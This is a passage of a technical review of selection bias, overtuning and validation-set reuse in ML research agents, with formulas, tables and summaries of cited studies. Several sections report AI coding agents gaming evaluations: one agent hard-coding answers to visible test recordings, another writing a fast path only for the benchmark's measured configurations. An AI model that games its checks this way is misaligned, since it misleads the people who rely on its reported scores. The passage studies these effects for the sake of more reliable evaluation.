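Measured losses are smaller in some recent systems. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* reports results for the language model GLM 5.2 on 29 MLE-bench tasks, with 24 hours per run. In one setup the model worked in a single long session. In the others, it worked in a series of sessions of up to six hours, and the setups differed in where each new session started. The figures are mean percentile ranks:

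| Where each new session started | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new sessions (one long session) | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| From the latest solution | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| From the best solution so far | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| From a solution chosen to balance high scores against neglected branches | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| From nothing | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

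One long session and a series of fresh starts produced almost equally good best solutions (71.2 and 71.0), but the long session's final choice was five points better than that of the fresh starts, so nearly all of its advantage came from selection. The long session's medal rate was 59.4% with the usual choice and 62.5% with the oracle's, a loss of about 3 points, compared with the 9 to 13 that Toledo and colleagues found. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks. The oracle may also have had fewer solutions to choose from in the long session, where the agent decides which ones to register as submissions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues likewise found a remaining gap of about 4 percentile points at 24 hours, in a system that scores all its programs on the same hidden data. All these figures come from oracle selection on finite test sets, so they too include some luck.

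Producing more candidates doesn't necessarily help. On a subset of 14 tasks, running three long sessions in parallel raised the percentile rank of the best solution from 69.3 to 71.8, but the submitted solutions won medals in 52.4% of runs, compared with 55.7% for a single session. When the three sessions could also send each other messages, the submitted solutions won medals in 33.3% of runs and the best solutions in 53.0%. These rates have wide intervals, roughly seven to ten points on either side.

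A smaller selection gap doesn't always mean a better submission. In a 12-hour version of the fresh-start setup, one session wrote a simple solution with a carefully designed validation split, and all later sessions started from it. The gap fell from 5.4 to 2.0 percentile points, but the best available solution also fell, from 68.0 to 63.3, and the submitted solution fell slightly, from 62.6 to 61.2.

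## Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

The winner's curse also affects ordinary selection on a validation set, where the highest of many scores tends to be partly due to luck. This happens even when the validation and test data come from the same distribution and nobody uses one score to decide what to try next.

### How far the highest score is too high

Suppose a model is right on a fraction p of all the cases it could ever meet. This is its true accuracy. On a validation set of n randomly drawn cases, its measured accuracy varies around p with a standard error of

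√(p(1 − p)/n).

Each validation case scores 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a model with true accuracy p, that score has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging over n independent cases divides the variance by n. With a true accuracy of 85% and 1,000 validation cases, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/1,000) ≈ 0.0113, or 1.13 percentage points. About two thirds of such models would score between 83.9% and 86.1%.

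Suppose a system trains 50 models that all have a true accuracy of 85%. If their errors are independent, their scores behave like 50 draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.13 points. The highest of 50 standard normal draws is 2.25 on average, so the best score will be about 2.25 × 1.13 ≈ 2.5 points too high. The system will therefore report an accuracy of about 87.5% for a model whose true accuracy is 85%.

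This overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. The multiplier is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000, so a thousand equally good models would raise the best score by only 3.7 points. The size of the validation set matters more, because quadrupling it halves the error for any number of candidates.

In this example only the level is wrong. The selection gap is zero, because no model is better than the one the system picked. Real differences between the models make the overstatement smaller, and *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) gives a proof that they can never make it larger. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for a choice among three options with equally spaced true values. Both the spacing and the overstatement are in units of the standard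 error:

| Spacing between true values | Winner's score too high by | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Noise harms the choice itself most when the options differ moderately in true performance. A wrong choice does no harm when the options are equally good, and it rarely happens when they are far apart.

### Errors that the models share

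The figure of 2.5 points assumes that the 50 models make their mistakes independently. But they are all scored on the same validation cases, and most of them tend to get a mislabelled example or a blurred photograph wrong. A validation set with many hard cases therefore lowers every score without changing the models' ranking, which depends only on cases that some models get right and others get wrong.

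If two models each have 85% accuracy and their errors are independent, one would be right and the other wrong on 25.5% of cases (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). For variations on a single program, that might happen on only 5% of cases. The difference between two of their scores on n cases then has a variance of 0.05/n, and each model contributes half of it. With 1,000 cases, the noise specific to each model has a standard error of √(0.05/(2 × 1,000)), or 0.5 points. The highest score among 50 such models would be about 1.1 points too high, compared with 2.5 points if their errors were independent.

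*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) includes this split between shared and individual error in its model of selection. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites a related 2019 proof by Mania and colleagues that the guarantees for a reused test set improve when the candidate models mostly agree. A greedy search agent's candidates are often small changes to one program, so its reported score should be less inflated than the formula for independent errors predicts. Its choices are not necessarily better, because programs that agree on most cases also differ less in true accuracy.

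### The share of the possible gain that selection recovers

To see what noise does to the choice, let the true accuracy of the candidates vary. Write the validation score of candidate i as

Vᵢ = qᵢ + eᵢ,

where the true accuracies qᵢ have standard deviation t and the errors eᵢ have standard deviation s. Let κ be the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates (2.25 for 50).

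The scores have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), so the highest of them lies κ√(t² + s²) above the average candidate. Only part of that lead is real. When accuracies and errors are both normal, a candidate whose score is x points above average has an expected true accuracy t²/(t² + s²) × x above average. Multiplying the two gives the winner's real advantage over an average candidate:

κ√(t² + s²) × t²/(t² + s²) = κt²/√(t² + s²).

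An oracle that knew the true accuracies would pick the highest of them and gain κt. Dividing the winner's real advantage by the oracle's gives

share recovered = t/√(t² + s²).

With t = 1 point and s = 1.13 points, selection by validation score recovers 66% of what the oracle would gain. With four times the validation data, s falls to 0.56 and the share rises to 87%. For 50 candidates with t = 1 and an average accuracy of about 85%, the results at different sizes of validation set are as follows:

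| Validation cases | s (points) | Share recovered | Winner's score too high by (points) | True accuracy lost compared with the oracle (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.26 | 40% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 66% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 4,000 | 0.56 | 87% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 16,000 | 0.28 | 96% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The highest score overstates the chosen model's performance by more than that model falls short of the best one. With 1,000 cases, the chosen model's score is 1.9 points too high, but its true performance is only 0.8 points below that of the best model.

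The number of candidates cancels out, so the share of the available gain that an agent gets equals the correlation between validation scores and true accuracy. By the same reasoning, the correlation of 0.64 estimated earlier between validation and test scores would mean that an agent gets about 64% of the gain available from choosing by test score.

The formula assumes that true accuracies and errors are normally distributed and independent of each other, that the errors have the same spread for every candidate, and that the candidates are independent draws from one pool. Errors that all candidates share don't count towards s. Under these assumptions, adding candidates always raises the winner's expected accuracy, because κ keeps growing. The decline that Toledo and colleagues saw in their 90-hour runs must therefore be either a fluctuation between runs or the result of something the formula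 leaves out.

Hu and Tang tested a version of this model on real selections, using language models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions, four versions at a time. The researchers repeatedly split 600 questions into a small selection set and a remainder, picked the version that scored best on the selection set, and compared its lead over the average of the four on both parts. With 16 selection questions, between 1% and 51% of the measured lead was real, depending on the setting. The normal model predicted this fraction with an average error of 6 percentage points over nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions. It overestimated the fraction where a few rewrites failed badly, because a normal distribution does not account for a long tail of failures. It would probably overestimate the fraction for pools of agent-written programs for the same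 reason.

The same paper also compares the size of the overestimate with the model's predictions. It uses 72 cases in which a system replaced its starting instruction with one from its first batch of rewrites, before anyone had used the selection set for another decision. With 16 selection questions, the measured gain was too high by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. With 64 questions the average overestimate was 3.2 points against a predicted 3.8, and with 256 it was 0.1 against a predicted 1.3. The predictions are this close only for averages, and in single settings they missed by up to about six points.

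### Cawley and Talbot on unequal noise

The usual reference for the winner's curse in machine learning is Cawley and Talbot (2010), *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, although Ng had warned in 1997 that the model with the lowest validation error may not be the best one. Cawley and Talbot split the error of a validation score into bias, its average error over many possible samples, and variance, how much it changes from one sample to the next. Researchers had long praised leave-one-out cross-validation for being almost unbiased, but Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance is at least as important for choosing between models. High variance often ranks the wrong model first, whereas a bias shared by all the models does not change their order.

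Their most telling experiment compares two versions of one classifier on 13 datasets. The simple version has two settings to tune. The flexible version has a separate scale for every input feature, so it has 14 settings on a heart-disease dataset with 13 features. It contains the simple version as a special case, so with ideal settings it could never be worse. The researchers tuned both by leave-one-out cross-validation. The flexible version had the better average validation score on 11 of the 13 datasets, but it had the higher test error on 8 of those 11. On the heart-disease data, its validation error was 13% lower than the simple version's, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

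Here the curse changes which version ranks higher, as well as inflating the scores. Tuning 14 settings gives far more opportunity to fit chance patterns in the 170 training examples than tuning two, so luck inflates the flexible version's best score more. Anyone who compared the two by validation score would usually have chosen the worse one. In an agent's search tree, a program that tunes many settings internally and reports the best result has the same unfair advantage over a program that trains one model.

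Cawley and Talbot also tuned the flexible version on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. The average validation error fell at every step, but the average true error fell for only 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. Independent draws from a pool cannot produce such a rise. Here, the tuning algorithm used the validation error to decide where to move next, and this feedback has effects beyond the winner's curse.

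### Overtuning

Overtuning is tuning that keeps improving the validation score while true performance falls. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, turned this idea into a quantity that researchers can measure. Let ŝⱼ be the solution with the best validation score after j trials, and q its true performance, with higher meaning better. Overtuning after t trials is

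max q(ŝⱼ) − q(ŝₜ), with the maximum over j = 1, …, t.

Overtuning compares the current leader with all the solutions that led earlier. It can't exceed the selection gap in true performance, because that gap also counts good solutions that never led. A validation-test gap that all the leaders share doesn't produce overtuning.

To compare different tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest improvement any leader achieved over the first solution. Suppose the first solution has a true accuracy of 80%, a later leader reaches 90%, and the final one has 88%. Overtuning is 2 points, and relative overtuning is 2/10, or 0.2. A value of 1 means the final choice performs the same as the first solution, and a value above 1 means it performs worse.

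The researchers computed this for tuning runs from seven published studies that had recorded both validation and test scores. All of these runs tried settings at random or from a fixed grid, so earlier scores did not affect which settings were tried next, and adaptive reuse cannot explain the results. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning. Relative overtuning was below 0.1 in 70% of runs and above 1 in about 10%. The studies differed widely. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs showed some overtuning and over 15% ended worse than they began.

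These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved on the first solution by more than 0.001, because the ratio becomes unstable. Some of those runs may have got worse with tuning, so the true frequency of harm could be higher than 10%. Noise in the test scores causes an error in the other direction. Picking the best former leader by test score rewards luck, just as oracle selection does, so some of the small values are probably noise.

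Overtuning isn't a reason to tune less. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a procedure that tries one setting and has a test error of 0.35, and another that tries ten. In the second, the setting with the best validation score so far has a test error of 0.20 at one point, but the one chosen at the end has a test error of 0.22. Only the second procedure has overtuned, yet its final test error is still much lower.

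In a closer analysis of 14,400 runs with 500 settings each, longer tuning made overtuning more likely, but the effect levelled off. The learning algorithm mattered more. The odds of overtuning were five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model. This difference is consistent with Cawley and Talbot's result.

### Remedies and their costs

According to *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024), overtuning has no agreed solution. Some remedies correct the winner's score, some improve the choice of winner, and some do both.

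More validation data makes the scores less noisy. In the runs that Schneider and colleagues analysed, the odds of overtuning were about half as high with datasets of 5,000 examples as with 500. Bertran and colleagues had research agents try up to 50 models on each of five classification tasks, with validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 cases. Validation accuracy differed from accuracy on untouched data by at most 1.9 points. For comparison, if 50 equally good models with 85% accuracy were scored on 5,000 cases, noise alone would be expected to inflate the highest score by 1.1 points. Larger validation sets require more labelling, and halving the noise takes four times as many cases. If the dataset is fixed, the extra cases have to come out of the training data.

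Cross-validation gets around this by using every example for validation once. Repeating it with new random folds reduces the noise further, but by less than one might expect, because every repeat uses the same examples. If single repeats have variance σ² and correlation ρ with each other, the average of R repeats has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/R.

More repeats don't reduce the first term. With a correlation of 0.7, five repeats lower the standard error by 13%, while five times as much data would lower it by 55%. Schneider and colleagues' estimates also show diminishing returns from repeats. Five-fold cross-validation reduced the average selection gap by 0.0058 compared with a single holdout, and repeating it five times reduced the gap by 0.0074. One round therefore gave nearly four fifths of the reduction that five rounds did, in a fifth of the computing time.

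Nested cross-validation corrects the inflated score. It sets aside one fold, runs the entire tuning procedure on the rest, including its own inner cross-validation, and scores the winner on the fold it set aside, then repeats this for each of the other folds. With 100 settings and five folds at both levels, ordinary cross-validation needs 500 training runs and the nested version needs 2,505 more. The average of the outer scores is free of the winner's curse because no outer fold influences the choice it is used to score. Cawley and Talbot compared nested cross-validation with the common shortcut of tuning once on all the data and then cross-validating the winner. The shortcut made the error rate look lower on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, even though there were only two hyperparameters to tune.

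Nested cross-validation rarely improves the choice much. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, used nested and ordinary cross-validation to choose among 12 learning algorithms on 115 datasets. The two methods picked the same algorithm 62% of the time, and when they disagreed, the difference in accuracy on new data was usually smaller than the error of the estimates. Wainer and Cawley limit this conclusion to algorithms with few settings, since theirs had at most three. Even with so few, ordinary cross-validation ranked gradient boosting, which had the most settings, first on average, while nested cross-validation ranked it third. For a search agent, nesting would mean repeating the whole search once per fold, so with five folds a 24-hour run would need five more runs of nearly the same length. The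 resulting estimate would describe the agent's typical output on that task, not the program it submits.

Another approach is to distrust small leads. Under the one-standard-error rule, which comes from Breiman's 1984 work on decision trees, the user subtracts the best score's standard error from that score and takes the simplest model that scores above the result. If the best of the 50 models scores 87.5%, with a standard error of about one point, the user picks the simplest model above 86.5%. In the normal model, the rule can only lower expected accuracy, because the candidate with the highest score also has the highest expected accuracy. The rule helps when chance inflates the scores of complex models more than those of simple ones, as in Cawley and Talbot's comparison. It also requires a ranking by complexity, which is hard to define for programs that differ in many ways, and a reliable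 standard error, for which k-fold cross-validation has no unbiased estimator. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2024 simulation of clinical prediction models in which the rule made the predicted risks badly wrong in small samples.

Averaging the predictions of the top few candidates avoids relying on one lucky score. In the example with 50 models and 1,000 cases, the top five are on average about 0.4 points less accurate than the top one, so averaging helps only if canceling the five models' mistakes gains more than that. Their mistakes cancel less when the models are alike. The user also has to run five models instead of one. Cawley and Talbot tested a related idea by tuning the classifier on five separate samples and using the median of the resulting settings. This lowered the test error even on artificial data where no test example was used in the tuning. Part of the improvement may come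 from five samples containing more data than one.

Finally, a system can hold back some labelled data for the last choice. Scoring only the leading candidates on this data takes little compute, but every earlier comparison has to be made without it. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 thesis by Lévesque, who tuned classifiers on 118 datasets and found that a separate selection set made the final models worse for this reason. Hu and Tang chose the best rewritten instruction on one half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. Over whole runs, this ended 1.6 points below accepting the best score, with a standard error of 1.2.

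Fresh data is more useful for measuring how good the final choice is. A single finalist's score on new cases has no selection bias, but comparing five finalists on them brings back a smaller winner's curse. Hu and Tang scored only the starting instruction and a late one on 64 fresh questions, using about a tenth of the resources the search took. This removed the average bias from the reported improvement and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error was still about as large as a typical improvement, and they estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

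## Reusing one validation set throughout a search

A search agent writes each program in response to earlier scores, so its later candidates depend on the particular examples in the validation set, even if the agent never sees them. Luck can therefore affect which candidates get written as well as which one is picked, whereas it can affect only the pick when the candidates are fixed in advance. Research in adaptive data analysis, the branch of statistics that studies such reuse, shows that feedback can cause far more overfitting than a single choice among fixed candidates, though in practice it usually causes much less than it could.

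### The bound for models fixed in advance

Suppose k models exist before anyone looks at a validation set of n independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that one model's validation accuracy V lies more than ε from its true accuracy q:

P(|V − q| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n).

The chance that this happens to at least one of the k models is at most k times as large. Setting 2k exp(−2ε²n) equal to an acceptable failure probability d and solving for ε gives

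ε = √(ln(2k/d)/(2n)).

With 5,000 examples and d = 0.05, the margin is 1.9 percentage points for one fixed model, 2.8 for 50 and 4.2 for a million. There is a 95% probability that every score lies within that margin of its true value. The margin grows slowly with the number of fixed models, k, because k appears only inside a logarithm.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for a model that doesn't depend on the validation examples. An agent's second program does depend on them, because the agent wrote it after seeing a score computed from them. The argument still works if k counts every program the agent might have written. Accuracy on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 values, each of which could lead to a different second program, and each second program has 5,001 possible scores. By the fiftieth program there are about 5,001⁴⁹ possible programs, and the margin is 20 points. A bound that wide is valid,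 but it is useful only if real errors can come close to it.

### Combining random guesses by vote

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that they can. Their attack on a competition leaderboard needs no model at all. For a task with two classes, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Submit k lists of labels chosen by coin flips.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each example, take the majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

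With 4,000 hidden labels, the number in their experiment, a random list scores 50% on average, with a standard error of 0.79 points. Out of 1,000 such lists, the better half average 50.63%, so each kept list has a 50.63% chance of being right on any given label. A majority vote of these 500 lists combines their small advantages and is right on about 61% of the hidden labels, but it is right only half the time on new examples.

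Only the last submission used feedback. If all 1,001 lists had been fixed in advance, then by the formula, every score would be within 3.6 points of its true value, and the best random list would score about 52.6%. Using feedback once raises the overstatement from 2.6 points to 11. The overstatement is roughly 0.22√(k/n), so quadrupling the number of submissions doubles it.

An analyst can do the same thing by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated a dataset with 10,000 features of pure noise and random labels, and split it into 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples. Their simulated analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was large enough in each, then combined the 500 strongest into a simple classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout data, although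 no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A search agent that tries features one at a time and keeps whatever raises the validation score does much the same.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that reveals less information. It releases a new score only when a model beats the best score so far by more than a margin η, and rounds that score to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score.

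Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be at most about 1/η improvements. Anyone with a list of which submissions improved, and to what value, can reconstruct everything the participant saw. Because the list is short, it has few possible versions, so the participant could have reached only a limited number of models, and the bound for fixed models applies to all of them. With a suitable η, the error is at most of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). This grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k, whereas the voting attack on an ordinary leaderboard gains in proportion to √k. However, participants learn nothing about the exact quality of a model that doesn't count as an improvement.

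In a second version of the Ladder, a new model must beat the best one so far by at least the standard error of the difference between them, so no margin has to be set in advance. The voting attack inflated scores only slightly against this version. Blum and Hardt also used it to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The resulting ranking was nearly the same as Kaggle's, with no statistically significant differences, so the restriction had little effect on honest participants.

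The protection weakens when one person gets feedback through several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has. For a validation set of fixed size, eight accounts would roughly double the error bound. Parallel search agents that share their findings are similar to one participant with several accounts.

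Reporting scores on several criteria causes a related problem, because a model that sets no overall record can still set one on some weighting of the criteria. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks with a variant of the voting attack, using up to 32,768 submissions. In one condition, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task.

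| Average over four benchmarks | Overall records only | Scores by task |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between reused and held-out scores (90th percentile) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Attacks that ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data | 49% | 95% |

The attack shows that the problem can occur, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often it occurs in ordinary development. A search agent that prints its accuracy for every class or subgroup does give itself this richer feedback.

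### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues instead proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, through which the analyst queries the holdout data. When the analyst asks for a model's accuracy, Thresholdout compares the model's accuracy on the training and holdout data. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy plus random noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

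The noise makes the answers almost independent of any single holdout example, a property known as differential privacy, which keeps the analyst from overfitting to the holdout set. The analyst can ask a number of questions exponential in the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them concern overfitted models. In the experiment on pure-noise data, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy estimate of 63%. When 20 of the features carried a real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

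The formal guarantee requires more holdout data than most searches have. For 50 questions, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about five million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments and don't intend the proof's values for direct use.

Many modern models reach nearly perfect accuracy on their training data, so the comparison would fail almost every time and quickly exhaust the budget. The theorem also holds with other estimates in place of training accuracy, so a search agent could use a cross-validation score computed within the training data. The holdout set would then reveal information only when that score was clearly wrong.

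### Kaggle's public and private leaderboards

*AIRA_2* describes overfitting as inevitable when a long search uses one validation set both to improve programs and to choose the final one. The worst case makes this plausible, but overfitting has been much smaller in recorded cases of reuse.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) is the largest study of human competitors. It covers 120 Kaggle competitions, in which entrants saw their scores on the public part of the test set throughout and their scores on the private part only at the end. A submission that had adapted to the public examples should do worse on the private ones.

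In most of 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points, and it was positive about as often as negative. The most popular competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test cases. On a two-class task of that size, a vote over that many random lists of labels would have a public score about eight points above its true accuracy. The real submissions had nearly equal public and private scores, even among the top 10%.

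Five competitions had much larger differences, but each difference had another likely cause. One competition didn't split its public and private test data randomly, another drew about 4,000 test cases from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 cases. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

The researchers did find signs of adaptation. In the four most popular competitions, differences too large to be likely by chance were more common among the top 10% of submissions than among teams' first submissions, which had received no feedback. The effects were usually below one point. These findings concern score levels. The researchers chose not to study changes in rank, because chance alone can reorder many submissions with nearly equal scores. Progress measured on the old test set of the image benchmark ImageNet also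 largely held up on new test sets.

### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

The Kaggle results come from people, who were allowed only a few submissions a day. An AI agent can query a validation set hundreds of times in one run. Bertran and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus agents overfit under these conditions, and why they might not. They used eight datasets, five for the classification tasks mentioned earlier and one each for an image diffusion model, a model of human preferences and a small language model.

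Their explanation is that successful strategies are short. An agent may see hundreds of scores, but it often ends up with a brief recipe, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a learning rate. A recipe that short can hold little information about the chance features of the validation set.

To test this, one agent, the explorer, searched with full validation scores. Each time it reached a new best score, a second agent condensed the strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A third agent, the reproducer, had to build the model from only this note and the training data. It came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three failures were on the image-classification datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With a 64-token limit, the total was also 38. The explorer's validation and holdout scores stayed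 close on all eight datasets.

The 5% criterion is lenient where accuracy is high. On the census and film-review tasks, reproducers with an empty note reached 79.2% and 91.1%, while the best models in a parallel experiment reached 81.9% and 94.3%. These are relative differences of about 3.5%, so an empty note would probably have passed. The gene-expression result is more convincing, because reproducers with an empty note reached only 61.8%, compared with 74.9% for the best model in the parallel experiment.

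The 32-token limit doesn't give a tight guarantee either. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows so many possible notes that the bound for 5,000 examples is again about 20 points. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model. Bertran and colleagues treat the length of the note as a rough measure of how much information a strategy contains.

### One bit of feedback

In the parallel experiment, the system told the explorer after each query only whether the new model had beaten the best one so far. On all eight datasets, the explorer did as well on the holdout data as it did with full scores, or slightly better. It evidently made little use of the exact scores, and the differences that guided it were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

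One bit of feedback per query can still be unsafe, since the voting attack works using only whether each submitted list scored at least 50%. Comparing each model with the best so far is safer because improvements become rare, so the record of answers contains little information.

Bertran and colleagues turned this into a bound by fixing a limit of 50 queries and seven improvements in advance. The first model always counts as an improvement. To know which model made the j-th improvement, one only has to know which j − 1 of the other 49 queries also received a yes, or would have needed to. The number of possible records is therefore

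N_j = C(49, j − 1),

where C counts the ways of choosing j − 1 queries out of 49. Dividing the failure probability d equally among the seven improvements and applying the bound for fixed models gives

ε_j = √(ln(2N_j/(d/7))/(2n)).

With n = 5,000 and d = 0.05, the margin is 2.4 points for the first improvement (N₁ = 1) and 4.7 points for the seventh (N₇ ≈ 14 million). Counting every possible exact score gave a margin of 20 points for the same 50 queries, so hiding the exact scores makes the guarantee much stronger.

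The largest gap on the five classification tasks, the 1.9 points mentioned earlier, was smaller still. The margins can also be used to compare checkpoints. When the intervals of two checkpoints don't overlap, the later model is truly better, with 95% confidence across the whole run. Smaller improvements remain uncertain.

The guarantee weakens with longer searches and smaller validation sets. With 500 queries and 30 improvements, the margin for the last improvement would be about 11 points. With the original limits but only 200 validation examples, it would be 23 points. An agent could overfit that much without violating the bound, though it may overfit less.

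### When agents do overfit

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their agents overfit. They gave the agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. On some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Reproducers with notes of up to 128 tokens failed to come within 5% of the validation result at each of those 38 checkpoints and at six of the other 64.

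Failure to reproduce is therefore a promising warning sign, but this was an easy test because the agents had mostly trained on the validation examples, a much cruder form of overfitting than adapting to validation scores. We don't know whether the method would detect a few points of overfitting from an ordinary search, particularly since it allows differences of up to 5%.

Agents can also fit visible examples without being told to. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents to write software that takes an imperfect transcript of a recitation and identifies which Quran verses were recited. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 had three runs each. The score adds up three kinds of error, so lower is better, and an empty program scores 2.0.

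In the first study, the agents could see all 258 transcripts, and a failure report included the correct answers. Codex had the better average score, 0.007 against 0.078 for Claude Code. But each of Codex's final programs had 19 to 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, many of them answers to particular recordings, while Claude Code's programs had no such numbers. The study had no held-out recordings, so it couldn't measure how much of Codex's lead would hold on new ones.

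For the second study, the researchers set aside 107 recordings, told the agents about them, removed the answers from the report and isolated the runs from each other. The memorised answers disappeared, though with four changes at once it is unclear which of them mattered. Each agent optimised its score on the other 151 recordings:

| Run | Optimised score | Held-out score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
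| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.055 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.079 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.543 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.071 |

The average gap was 0.052 for Claude Code and 0.231 for Codex. Most of Codex's gap comes from a single error in its second run, where the program classified a non-recitation as a recitation. The held-out data had only two non-recitations, so this error added 0.5 to that run's gap. Without it, Codex's average gap would be 0.065, close to Claude Code's.

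The optimised scores were badly wrong as estimates of held-out error, but choosing a program by them would have made little difference to that error. Codex 1 had the best optimised score by a narrow margin. Its held-out error was more than ten times that score, but only 0.008 worse than that of the best of the six programs. Codex's long effort to push its score towards zero made the score useless for predicting held-out error, but it did not make the programs worse.

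An agent can also overfit by recognising the test conditions, without memorising any answers. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three language models speed up programs for graphics processors, keeping a new version only if it ran faster on a few measured configurations. Of the 53 programs that became at least 5% faster on those configurations, 16 did not become at least 5% faster on a held-out configuration. An audit attributed nine of these failures to code tuned for the measured configurations. In one case, the model wrote a fast path for the measured configuration and left the general path slow. The program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the measured configuration, but 0.9 times as fast on the held-out one. Two other failures were harmless because the hardware left no room for a gain.

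Reusing a validation set was mostly harmless when agents received one overall score from thousands of hidden examples and used it to choose between broad strategies. It did harm when agents could see the answers, or when there were so few test conditions that a program could recognise them. The voting attack and the noise experiment show that combining many small choices, each justified by a slight rise in the score, is risky even when the examples stay hidden. Tuning the weights of a large ensemble on the validation set is closer to this than picking a network type is.

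All the guarantees for reused data also assume that the validation examples come from the same distribution as the cases the model will later be used on. Gallego's held-out configurations differed in size or type from the measured ones, so the failures there reflect both overfitting and distribution shift. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It let agents edit training programs for up to 500 rounds, and by round 300 the gains on the score that guided the search were 2.0 to 2.6 times the gains on held-out tests. But the held-out tests deliberately used different tasks. For example, when agents optimised a model on school mathematics problems, the held-out test included science questions, where a real improvement in mathematics might only partly carry over.

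## Split choices, leakage and bugs that make scores unreliable

Two validation scores are comparable only if they measure the same thing. In many search agents they don't, because each program defines its own split and metric and reports its own score. The agent may then select one program over another for reasons unrelated to their quality.

### When every program scores itself

The mildest problem is a lucky split. In the earlier example of 50 similar programs that are all validated on the same 1,000 examples, the noise specific to each program has a standard error of 0.5 points. If each program is instead validated on its own random 1,000 examples from a pool of 5,000, any two programs share about a fifth of their examples, and one may get harder examples than the other. The noise that affects comparisons then rises to about 1.03 points. If the programs' true accuracies have a standard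 deviation of one point, selection recovers 70% of the possible gain instead of 89%.

Programs may also report different metrics. If 10% of patients are ill, a program that calls everyone healthy has an accuracy of 90%. Its area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it rates an ill patient as more at risk than a healthy one, is 0.5, the same as for random guessing. An agent that compares one program's accuracy with another's area under the curve can't tell which is better.

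An agent can receive the wrong score even when the program computed it correctly. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* reports that in MLEvolve, a language model extracts the score from whatever text the program prints. If a program printed 0.81, 0.84, 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 for its five folds, the model could mistakenly record 0.86 instead of the mean, 0.82.

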